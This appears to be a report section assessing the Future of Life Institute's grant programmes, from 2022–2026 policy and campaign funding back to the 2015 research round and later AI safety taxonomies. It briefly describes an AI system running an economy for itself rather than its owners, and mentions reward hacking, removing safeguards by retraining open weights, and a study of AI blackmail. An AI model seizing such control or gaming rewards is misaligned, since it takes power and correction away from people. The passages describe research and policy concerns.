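Since 2021 FLI has also run eight programmes for work other than technical AI safety. The early ones paid mostly for research, while the most recent paid for work by churches, campaigners and online video creators.

| Year | Subject | Money offered | Who could apply | Awards | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Effects of nuclear war | At least $3 million | Researchers at universities and non-profits | 10 | Money allocated |
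| 2024 | AI and the UN's development goals | $15,000 each | Researchers with a non-profit host | 10 | Money allocated |
| 2024 | Global institutions to govern AGI | $15,000 each | Researchers with a non-profit host | 6 | Closed |
| 2024 | AI and the concentration of power | Up to $4 million | Academics, non-profits, civil society groups | 13 | Money allocated |
| 2024 onwards | US–China AI governance | – | PhD students | – | Closed |
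| 2025 | Engaging the public and particular groups | Up to $5 million | Academics, non-profits, associations | 14 | Completed |
| 2025 onwards | Digital media about AI | $100,000 a month | Online creators | 30 by April 2026 | Open |
| 2026 (deadline) | Religious projects on the race to AGI | Up to $1.5 million | Religious bodies and other non-profits | 16 | Completed |

The table combines the Future of Life Institute's list of programmes with its pages for each call. A dash marks a figure missing from the list. The figures for digital media come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2024) announced the winners of the two $15,000 programmes together, as 16 grants worth $240,000, so the six awards for global institutions are among those 16.

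FLI lists no call that opened after the religious one closed in February 2026. It still accepts applications from video makers and other creators, but decisions now take longer than usual.

### Nuclear war and development goals

In 2022 FLI gave an award to the scientists who discovered nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. It then offered money for research on what a nuclear war would do to people. The *FLI August 2022 Newsletter* (2022) lists the topics as how the war might unfold, how much fuel there is to burn, how cities catch fire, how the climate responds and how people suffer.

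Alan Robock of Rutgers University received $500,000, the top of the usual range. His team had already estimated how many people could die after soot cut food production and survivors ate their stores. The Future of Life Institute's *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security* gives totals of more than 2 billion for a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion for one between the United States and Russia. The team had used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and a fault in any of them could have changed the totals a great deal, which is a good reason to fund more research.

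In 2024 FLI sought research on AI's benefits. Jones (2024) wrote in *Realising Aspirational Futures* that the hope of AI ending poverty or curing diseases helps drive companies' race to build more powerful systems, but that nobody knows how powerful a system has to be to deliver those benefits. FLI asked researchers to pick one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals on poverty, health, energy or climate, measure how AI had affected it so far, and project the effect to 2030.

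The promise of better health is a weaker reason to race to build AGI if existing software can already spot dangerous pregnancies, because a health ministry could use that software now. It is also a weaker reason if mothers are dying because the nearest clinic is a day's walk away, since AGI may not help much with that.

The Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposals evaluating the impact of AI* (2024) reports more than a hundred proposals, most of them from poorer countries. Each of the ten winners had to write a paper of about ten pages by 13 September. Two studied maternal deaths. One of them, Nicholas Ngepah, planned to compare AI's effects from 2000 to 2022 in places with high and low death rates. Countries that adopt more AI also tend to have more money for hospitals, so a careless comparison would attribute the effects of that money to AI.

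Andrés García-Suaza's team in Bogotá planned to rate Colombian occupations by their exposure to AI, then track jobs and household incomes from 2018 to 2023. Most of that period preceded ChatGPT, so the data provide little evidence about the systems people now worry about. FLI has published eight of the ten papers, which is a good return on $150,000.

### Designs for governing AGI

The Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* defined AGI as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks. FLI assumed that a stable world would have no AGI projects, one, or several under control, and asked applicants to say which they wanted. It considered a world stable if thorough risk assessments, rather than competition between companies, set the pace of development. This left applicants little room to argue that competition would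 produce good results.

Part of FLI's reasoning came from Anthony Aguirre, its executive director. He argued that even a perfectly obedient AGI would be dangerous, because whoever controlled it would quickly gain so much power that rival states might try to destroy it. He concluded that the great powers would have to build it together, or a new institution would have to take control of it as soon as it existed.

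| Researcher | Proposal | Paper that FLI published |
|---|---|---|
| Haydn Belfield, Cambridge | An inspection agency and a shared laboratory | Four institutions for governing frontier AI |
| Joel Christoph, European University Institute | A UN organisation with the only AGI project | The same organisation |
| Justin Bullock, Washington | A global agency run by governments and companies | Prospects for such an agency |
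| José Villalobos Ruiz, Institute for Law & AI | A treaty against misaligned AGI | Prospects for a framework convention on AI |
| Joshua Tan, Oxford and Metagov | A network of publicly funded laboratories | – |
| Katharina Zuegel, Forum on Information and Democracy | A "Fair Trade" scheme for AGI | – |

Belfield's plan, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, relies on control of computer chips. A country that wants a large stock of advanced chips would first have to commit to safe practices, which an International AI Agency would verify through inspections. Countries that refuse could not import the chips. One international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, would train all the most advanced models and share them under the agency's supervision.

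Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips and three months. A country that refuses inspection and can gather only 20,000 chips would need 15 months, which gives others a year to respond. But if its engineers find a training method that is five times as efficient, it would again need only three months. The plan also does not constrain a country that can make its own advanced chips. It is therefore better at delaying AGI than at preventing it for good.

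Christoph's organisation would enforce a ban on AGI until its members could start a joint project with adequate precautions. It would then pool their money and scientists, perhaps taking over companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and share the benefits among all members. According to Granted AI, which reproduces FLI's summaries, "rogue" projects would face severe sanctions and the major AI powers would have guaranteed seats on the executive council. Those seats might persuade the powers to join, but would make it harder to punish the countries most able to break the ban. Bullock's agency would make the companies partners instead of taking them over, but they would then help run the body that supervises them.

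Two of the researchers seem to have changed their plans. The title of Belfield's paper mentions a partnership of governments and companies led by the United States and its allies, not a CERN for AI. Villalobos Ruiz had planned to study a prohibition, but his paper with Matthijs Maas is about a framework convention, a treaty that usually sets general duties and leaves detailed rules for later. Governments would find that easier to sign than a prohibition, but it might ban very little at first.

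FLI acknowledged in its call that none of these ideas was entirely new. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts existing proposals into seven models, ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. FLI mostly paid people to work out the details. Much remains to be worked out, given that the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a European version would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Forethought, a research organisation, has since published the case for a different model, a US-led project like Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites. Its main argument is that such a project looks unusually feasible.

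### AI and the concentration of power

FLI's third call of 2024, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, includes a section headed "FLI's position on power concentration". The call defines power as control over money, labour and materials, over what people read and watch, or over government. FLI fears that AI will let one small group gain all three kinds of control and that "there would be no going back".

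AI could concentrate power in a company. If the company's AI systems learned to do most jobs, it would no longer need many workers, and the threat of a strike would lose its force. It could spend the money saved on wages on more computing power and lobbying. Voters who might object would be poorer because they had lost work, and less well informed because the company's systems also chose the news they saw. A government could reach the same position through surveillance. FLI also describes a version in which no person is in charge, because an AI system able to run an economy for its owners could also run it for itself.

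The company in this example has to stay ahead of its competitors. If ten companies sold equally good systems, they would have to cut their prices, and customers would keep much of the gain. FLI replies that today's largest technology companies became powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives, which anyone can use and modify. This is a reasonable warning against relying on open-source AI alone, but it does not show that one company will keep its lead.

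FLI describes nine of the 13 projects it funded:

- The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists planned articles on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military.
- CalMatters and The Markup, two news organisations, planned to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
- One team planned an index of how AI helps governments become authoritarian, and another a review of laws on mass surveillance.
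- Formation Research planned to forecast how power could become permanently "locked in".
- The Institute for Security and Technology planned guidance on weighing national security in competition cases against AI companies.
- Mila, an AI institute, planned to simulate social media and test defences against manipulation by AI.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) planned its own call for research on safeguards for open-weight models.
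- OpenMined planned a system to pay the owners of data.

CAIS's project addresses the conflict between sharing AI models and keeping their safeguards in place. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, smaller companies can use the model without depending on the developer, but anyone can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Safeguards that survived retraining would make it safer to spread power by sharing models.

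OpenMined wanted data owners, such as newspapers, to be paid when AI companies use their data. A newspaper would keep its archive on its own computers and answer each query there for a fee. The AI company would get answers but no copy of the archive, and the newspaper could refuse any use it disliked. This could work well for new material, but companies would still have the copies they already hold.

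Most of the nine projects investigate, measure or forecast concentrated power, and few would reduce it directly. None is about publicly owned AI or sharing income, though FLI had asked for both. FLI calls the projects "early efforts" and lists no results from them, but it has published papers from both $15,000 programmes.

Longview Philanthropy has since taken up the same subject. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered grants that were typically $100,000 to $2 million a year. It does not credit FLI's call, and many people were worried about the problem by then.

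### From researchers to organisers

In 2015 FLI let applicants choose most of the questions, but ten years later it started with a problem it had already identified. According to its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, many lawmakers understand AI's risks but do not feel enough public pressure to act, especially when technology companies lobby them.

FLI wanted projects that would educate and organise people. It strongly preferred teams with professional organisers, and its examples included large protests, online campaigns and "a movement that is impossible to ignore". Applicants had to set measurable goals and give evidence that their methods had worked elsewhere. These requirements are stricter than those many campaigns face, though a protest's attendance is much easier to measure than its effect on the law.

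The 14 projects include work with trade unions in Germany and Greece, a campaign by parents, and a dialogue between the United States, China and the EU on military AI. One grant supports efforts to "normalize an international AI scaling moratorium". Another went to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which had also won money under the power call. The institute's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes a plan to give pastors, imams and religious teachers practical tools for helping their communities with AI's risks.

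The Future of Life Institute required every applicant to its religious call to name "red lines", uses of AI that their tradition could never accept. The winners include a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries, a Reform Jewish project to inform rabbis, and Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa who plan a declaration on AI. The institute asked for early results within a year, so it is too soon to judge the results.

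The two engagement calls together offered up to $6.5 million, about as much as FLI awarded in the whole 2015 round. FLI also began paying creators with existing audiences. In September 2026, FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* gave priority to content about harmful incidents, loss of control and the industry's "race-to-replace". A separate grant in May, FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026), provided $250,000, more than all 16 research grants of July 2024 combined, to get storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

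### Should one funder pay for research and campaigns?

FLI has a good argument for funding more than technical research. Engineers might learn to make an AI system obey its owner, but that would not settle who should own it or what the owner may do with it. Those are political questions, and FLI complains that a few executives, officials and think tanks have dominated the debate. Research on treaties or competition law is also of little use if no politician wants to act on it.

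Paying creators is an efficient way to reach people, though views are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. ControlAI, a British campaign group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that all the videos on its own channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video it sponsored on someone else's channel received 1.6 million.

The main objection to funding research and campaigning together is that they need different attitudes to evidence. A researcher has to be willing to publish results that undercut what a campaigner has already decided to argue. FLI mixed the two from the start of these programmes. It said in its *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) that it wanted "new science and advocacy that can compel policymakers" to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Scientists may well find that the risk is terrible, but a funder should not need them to reach that conclusion.

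The development-goals programme gives critics better evidence. When FLI announced the grants in July 2024, Emilia Javorsky, who directed the programme, said that AI's benefits "could largely already be realized" with systems built for specific problems. The researchers were supposed to find out whether that was true, and their papers were not due for another two months. FLI later wrote that the papers confirmed "the fact" that the most important AI projects lacked the recognition and funding they deserved, which a study of Colombian jobs or climate education cannot show.

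A funder can produce a one-sided literature through its choice of projects, even if no researcher slants their work. Suppose ten equally careful teams want to study whether open-source AI spreads power, and five lean towards yes and five towards no. If the funder chooses one team that leans yes and four that lean no, and each finds what it expected, the answer will be no in 80% of the papers. FLI had already said in its power call that open-source AI would not be enough, and had warned applicants against equating wider access to AI with democracy. But it also invited research on when open source had reduced the concentration of power and when it had increased it.

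FLI has some safeguards. Confidential expert review makes it harder for staff to reward their friends, though the reviewers apply criteria that FLI wrote. FLI said in a note on a 2025 grant for investigative journalism that it had no editorial control over the reporting. That protects each article, but FLI still decides which journalists to support. Creators must disclose FLI's money, so viewers can take it into account.

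Critics also worry about the effect on public debate. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the newspaper that money for opposing camps had polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights. She blamed both sides. AI companies and their allies have funded large political committees of their own. Buterin has made a related complaint about FLI's campaigning.

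FLI has responded by looking for allies in every party. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, pointed out that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders had endorsed the same declaration on AI. In its engagement call, FLI said it was unlikely to fund "overly partisan" projects, and it barred religious grantees from lobbying or supporting candidates. *New RFP on extreme power concentration* sets out Longview's firmer rule, which excludes partisan proposals and those aimed at influencing elections. FLI's approach may well keep AI safety from becoming a left-wing or right-wing cause, but it does less about the division Hickok described between politicians who embrace AI safety and those who reject it.

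Online video also tempts creators to exaggerate. Drew Spartz said one of his videos about AI risk failed until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. He had found the detail in an Anthropic research paper. The newspaper does not connect him with FLI, but the creators FLI pays compete for the same viewers. FLI tells these creators that leading experts consider the risk of extinction a global priority, while the newspaper reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Both can be true because a risk can deserve attention without being imminent, but a short video can easily blur the difference.

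FLI could answer much of this criticism by funding research from people who disagree with it, but so far its rules make that difficult. It told applicants to the power call that projects "dismissive" of rapid progress in AI would probably fail. It let religious groups choose their own red lines, but a group that saw no need for any could not meet the requirement.

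## Did the grants create new academic work?

AI safety became a more respectable academic subject between 2015 and 2017, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claims part of the credit. In its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI wrote that it was "delighted to have helped the beneficial AI movement go mainstream in 2015". The claim is plausible, but counting papers can't settle it, because a grant can pay for research that would have happened anyway.

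A fair test compares each recipient's work before, during and after the grant, and checks who else was funding it. Suppose a professor who has studied airline timetables for ten years wins a safety grant, writes three papers on safety, and is still working on safety five years later. The grant may well have changed her career. But if the three papers continue her timetable research with new introductions, she has probably just relabelled it.

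Even researchers who really changed subject after winning a grant might have done so without it, since people who apply for safety grants are already interested in safety. The best test would compare the weakest winners with the applicants who only just missed out. If, for example, four of the eight weakest winners were still working on safety in 2020, and so were three of the eight strongest unsuccessful applicants, the grants would explain about one career in eight. FLI has not published the names of unsuccessful applicants, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

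### The 2017 review

Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund the first round, reviewed the projects in April 2017, a year and a half after they began. It knew the projects well but was not independent. Daniel Dewey, whose opinions appear throughout the review, had helped FLI run the round, and FLI's staff read the text before publication. Open Philanthropy left most projects unnamed to protect the researchers' reputations, so its judgements are hard to check.

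It put 29 of the 37 projects into groups, assuming that none of the groups overlap.

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help AI safety grow as a field |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Might have funded them itself; unlikely to have happened without the round |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely that at least some would have happened anyway |
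| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar projects anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Several of the older AI safety groups had close ties to it.

The nine promising projects, about a quarter of the awards, are the only ones Open Philanthropy explicitly judged unlikely to have happened without the round. The true number is probably higher, because Open Philanthropy did not say whether the four best projects would have happened anyway, and it left at least eight others out of its groups. It also had low confidence in these judgements.

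The review does not give the total awarded to each group. But awards to researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism total $2,146,192, or 32% of the round. If most of these awards funded projects that would probably have gone ahead in some form anyway, a large share of the money went to work that did not strictly need it.

That money could still have had an effect. Suppose an institute has $200,000 and plans to spend $100,000 of it on a study of AI policy. If FLI pays for the study, the institute can spend that $100,000 on something else, such as hiring another researcher. The grant's real effect is then that researcher's work, which will not appear in any report to FLI.

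Open Philanthropy also read the first-year reports from the eight or so projects that had been below the funding bar before it contributed. Six seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. That is a good result for the weakest proposals in the round, although the researchers wrote the reports themselves.

It had become somewhat more concerned, mainly about projects that dealt with safety in name but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. The small budgets, often about $60,000 a year, may have made this more likely, because a professor who can't hire anyone for a new subject has a strong reason to attach the grant to a project already under way.

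Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought its involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his own time. FLI would have run the round anyway, so Open Philanthropy thought its contribution had probably added relatively little to the wider benefits.

### 43 papers and 87 workshops

The review repeats FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or took part in, but neither number is a good measure of new work.

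The Future of Life Institute's list has 43 entries, but eight of them name no journal, conference or workshop. One of the eight is a 2013 technical report, which predates the grants. Matching authors to projects suggests that about 18 of the 37 projects produced all the papers, and that MIRI alone produced six of them.

The list also leaves out a good deal because it stops soon after the first year of research. It omits later papers that acknowledge FLI, such as the one on Certigrad. In July 2018 FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna still cited "over 40 papers", as Conn reported, so FLI had probably stopped counting.

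The number of workshops is even harder to interpret, because a grantee who spoke at someone else's meeting counts as having taken part. FLI's page describes 16 workshops as funded, including six run by MIRI. It also lists 19 talks that Stuart Russell gave between November 2015 and June 2016, two of them at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Russell was already one of the best-known people in AI and would have received many of these invitations without a grant.

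### Four recipients

Percy Liang of Stanford made the clearest change of direction. Before 2015 he was best known for teaching computers to understand language, for example by translating the question "Which rivers cross France?" into a database query. One of the first papers from his grant, on a program that answers only when it is certain, was still partly about language. He and his co-authors published it at a language conference and applied the method to the same kind of translation.

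By 2017 he was studying why models fail. He and his student Pang Wei Koh thanked FLI and Microsoft in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), a paper on tracing a model's prediction back to the examples it learned from. If a program mistakes a dog for a fish, an engineer could look for the photographs responsible by removing each one in turn and retraining the program, but with 10,000 photographs that means training it 10,000 times. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing each photograph without any retraining.

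Liang kept working on reliability after the grant. In 2021 his group helped release WILDS, a collection of tests for how well models perform after changes such as a new hospital or camera. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic adapted influence functions to large language models. The adaptation was research, not routine practice, but it is one of the closer links between a 2015 grant and later AI systems.

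FLI deserves some credit for Liang's change of subject, since its grant came early and supported his first papers in the new area, but it was one of several influences. Jacob Steinhardt, one of his doctoral students, was already interested in AI risk. Many others in machine learning were also turning to reliability, because researchers had recently found that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network. Open Philanthropy gave Liang a larger grant in 2017. FLI's money probably led Liang to change subject sooner, but he might well have done so anyway.

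Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, is a good example of a researcher who continued his earlier work. In 2013 he, Bart Selman and others published a method of estimating very large sums with random parity rules. At least two of the four papers FLI credits to his 2015 grant refine that method. His proposal made a real connection between the method and safety through self-driving cars, but he did not need to ask a new question to make it.

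This is close to what worried Open Philanthropy, though Ermon was open about it. He had proposed better methods of probabilistic reasoning and produced them. FLI's call allowed near-term work of this kind, and its reviewers accepted his argument.

His second FLI grant, in 2018, was for working out people's goals from how they behave in groups, a subject much closer to FLI's interests. The first grant may have drawn him towards this subject, but by 2016 his group was already studying how machines can learn by imitating people. He later became best known for helping to develop the methods behind AI image generators. The two grants supported useful work on safety but did not make safety his main subject.

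Russell also changed direction, but he had started before the grant. He had worked since the 1990s on how machines should reason when time is short, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. In 2014 he, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article warning about the risks of advanced AI. His FLI proposal combined these interests.

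A single grant can have mixed results, as the three papers on FLI's list show. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) started a line of research that is still active in 2026. The second paper is about robots that work out what their human partner is trying to do. The third is about tree search, a standard way of planning several moves ahead, and its title has no obvious connection to human values.

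In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, 16 times the size of his FLI grant. He would almost certainly have worked on human values without FLI, but the FLI grant gave him roughly a year's head start, during which his group completed the first version of CIRL.

The fourth recipient, Katja Grace's forecasting project AI Impacts, kept the same subject throughout. It already had a small grant from FHI, but by Grace's figures, FLI provided 85% of the two grants' total. Without FLI's money, AI Impacts would have had to find another donor quickly or cut back.

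Ermon and Grace both continued earlier work. Ermon had a university post and a method that other funders could easily support, but Grace depended on a few small donations. A funder that looked only for changes in research direction would miss its effect on AI Impacts.

### Workshops, agencies and the press

Open Philanthropy also suggested that the round might have had several indirect effects. The evidence is strongest for one of these, the workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", which Steinhardt and five others organised at a leading machine-learning conference in June 2016. FLI lists the workshop as funded, and Open Philanthropy confirmed that the grant supported it. All six organisers either led FLI projects or worked at MIRI, which had FLI funding.

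The participants discussed how to make programs withstand attacks, how to train machines to avoid rare disasters, and how to prove that a learned strategy obeys certain rules. An unnamed writer on FLI's page concluded that "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions". Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field, though Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers. The grant clearly helped the workshop happen, but nobody has shown how many people changed their research because of it.

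According to Open Philanthropy, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy was not sure whether the contact had anything to do with FLI's grant round.

NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), dated 28 August, invited research to "ensure that intelligent systems behave as intended", including ways to control how they behave after deployment and to change them when they go wrong. These aims resemble those of FLI's call, which were for AI systems to do what people want and to stay under human control once they are running. But the letter does not mention FLI, and it refers to growing interest among researchers in the field that NSF's existing programme covered.

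FLI's grants were due to start on 1 September, four days after the letter, so the research they funded cannot have influenced it. If FLI had an effect, it was through its open letter, its call for proposals or Russell himself. Open Philanthropy's account is specific enough to make some influence likely.

The letter was also a smaller step than the phrase "call for proposals" suggests. NSF described it as "neither a special competition nor a new program". It added no money, so proposals had to compete with all the others for an existing budget. The letter could still reassure a professor that safety was an acceptable subject.

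NSF started a dedicated programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, eight years later, in 2023. Its aims included making AI systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for it.

The third claim concerns the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced in 2016. Open Philanthropy thought the programme might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's round, but said it had no specific information that one caused the other. The only evidence is that the programme came after FLI had funded Manuela Veloso's work on robots that explain their actions. DARPA had good reasons of its own to start the programme, since soldiers and intelligence analysts have to decide whether to trust a machine's advice.

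Open Philanthropy also had the impression that journalists were describing AI risk more accurately and sympathetically, but it did not know how large the change was or whether the round had contributed to it. Many of these journalists were also reporting on Musk, Hawking and new AI systems, so the grants are unlikely to have been the main cause.

### What else changed between 2014 and 2017

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before FLI had any grant money. Its argument that very capable machines could be dangerous reached a much wider audience than earlier writing on the subject had. Musk publicly recommended the book that August, five months before his pledge, so it may have helped bring about both the grant round and the interest that followed.

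AI was also improving quickly. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A researcher who had thought advanced AI was far off could reasonably have changed her mind after watching the match, without reading anything by FLI.

New employers appeared too. Musk and others announced the AI laboratory OpenAI in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion. DeepMind was building a team to work on long-term safety, and Krakovna joined it. These laboratories could offer a young researcher a better salary and more computing power than an FLI project grant could.

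FLI's importance as a funder fell quickly. In 2014 MIRI, one of the largest groups working on the subject, spent about $1 million, so FLI's round, which paid out at least $2 million a year, was a large addition to the field. But in March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, five times as much per year. FLI's grants probably mattered most in 2015 and 2016, when academics had few other places to apply.

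*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from June 2016, may have done more than the grants to interest machine-learning researchers in AI safety. The paper, by six researchers, most of them at Google and OpenAI, described accidents that an office-cleaning robot might cause and suggested experiments that could be run with existing methods. Students could try these experiments without a grant or any opinion about superintelligence.

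The paper had some ties to FLI's round. Two of its authors, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had FLI grants, and a third, Dario Amodei, had reviewed proposals. But FLI does not list it among its grantees' papers, and Steinhardt's grant was for teaching high-school students. The overlap shows that FLI had found some of the right people early, but not that they needed its money to write the paper.

### Later ways of dividing the field

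FLI might also have influenced how researchers describe AI safety. In 2015 it divided the computer science of safety into verification, validity, security and control. If later researchers had adopted this scheme, that would suggest FLI had shaped the field beyond the work it funded.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used different headings. Its five problems were harmful side effects, reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task), scalable oversight (checking a system when a person's time is limited), safe exploration (learning without dangerous experiments) and distributional shift (handling data unlike the training data).

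In 2018 DeepMind's safety team proposed dividing AI safety into three areas: specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (being able to monitor and control it). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the last of which covers wider dangers such as cyberattacks.

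A 2025 meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials in Singapore produced another scheme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides technical safety into risk assessment, development and control.

The table below matches these headings to FLI's. The matches are rough, because each scheme divides the subject in a different way.

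| FLI, 2015 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | DeepMind, 2018 | *Unsolved Problems*, 2021 | Singapore, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | – | Robustness | – | Development |
| Validity | Side effects, reward hacking | Specification | Alignment | Development |
| Security | – | Robustness, assurance | Robustness, systemic safety | Development |
| Control | Scalable oversight | Assurance | Monitoring | Control |
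| No heading of its own | Safe exploration, distributional shift | Robustness | Robustness | Risk assessment |

None of the three schemes from 2016 to 2021 has verification, validity, security or control as a main heading. The term "robustness" caught on, but in a narrower sense than FLI's. In 2015 FLI used "robust" to describe AI whose benefits people can count on, while later researchers mostly meant systems that keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

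FLI's terms are much more prominent in the Singapore document. Its chapter on development has one section on specification and validation and another on verification, and control is one of the document's three main areas. The glossary repeats FLI's two questions, "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation.

The meanings of these terms have shifted, though. FLI defined verification as proving that a system has certain formal properties. Song and colleagues also accept "qualitative or quantitative justifications", which suits large neural networks better because engineers can rarely prove much about them. They use "validity" differently, to mean how well a test measures what it claims to. Control now means monitoring a system and intervening where needed, and the definition no longer requires a human to do this.

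Song and colleagues do not credit FLI with any of this. They correctly describe specification, validation and verification as a classic framework from safety engineering. They also name more than a dozen earlier frameworks that they drew on, including ones from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI. None is FLI's, though two of them, those by Anwar and Ji, appear to be surveys that FLI fellows helped to write.

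The wording still suggests that the phrases came from FLI. The older engineering version refers to building the "product" right, while FLI's call and the Singapore glossary both refer to having built the "system" right. Russell and Tegmark, two of the three people who drafted FLI's research priorities, were both on the eight-person committee that planned the 2025 document, and Tegmark was one of its five writing coordinators. The simplest explanation is that one of them brought the phrases to the 2025 document.

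The Singapore document by Song and colleagues also resembles FLI's 2015 call in scope. It covers research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and FLI had made nearly the same distinction between robust or beneficial AI and more capable AI. But FLI also wanted research in law, economics and policy, which the Singapore document leaves out.

The document also draws on work far older than FLI. It quotes a 1994 warning by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that the public will not accept autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". In 2015 Weld won $200,000 from FLI to design planning programs that avoid harmful side effects, a problem he had already raised in 1994. FLI's list includes a newspaper-style article from the project but no research paper.

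*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) kept the same definitions of verification, validation and control. It added a fourth main area, societal resilience, which covers preparing for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. This had been a short section under control in 2025, and they made it a main area because AI incidents had become more common. They also moved the monitoring of AI across society into this area.

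FLI's people were more involved this time. Russell and Tegmark sat on the steering committee, and FLI employees were among the writing coordinators and the secretariat. The document by Bengio and colleagues also had contributors from 13 countries, including staff of several leading AI companies, which means many people outside FLI accepted the terms. But the groups that devised the schemes of 2016, 2018 and 2021 had fewer ties to FLI and chose different terms. FLI's terms have lasted best in documents written partly by the people who introduced them.
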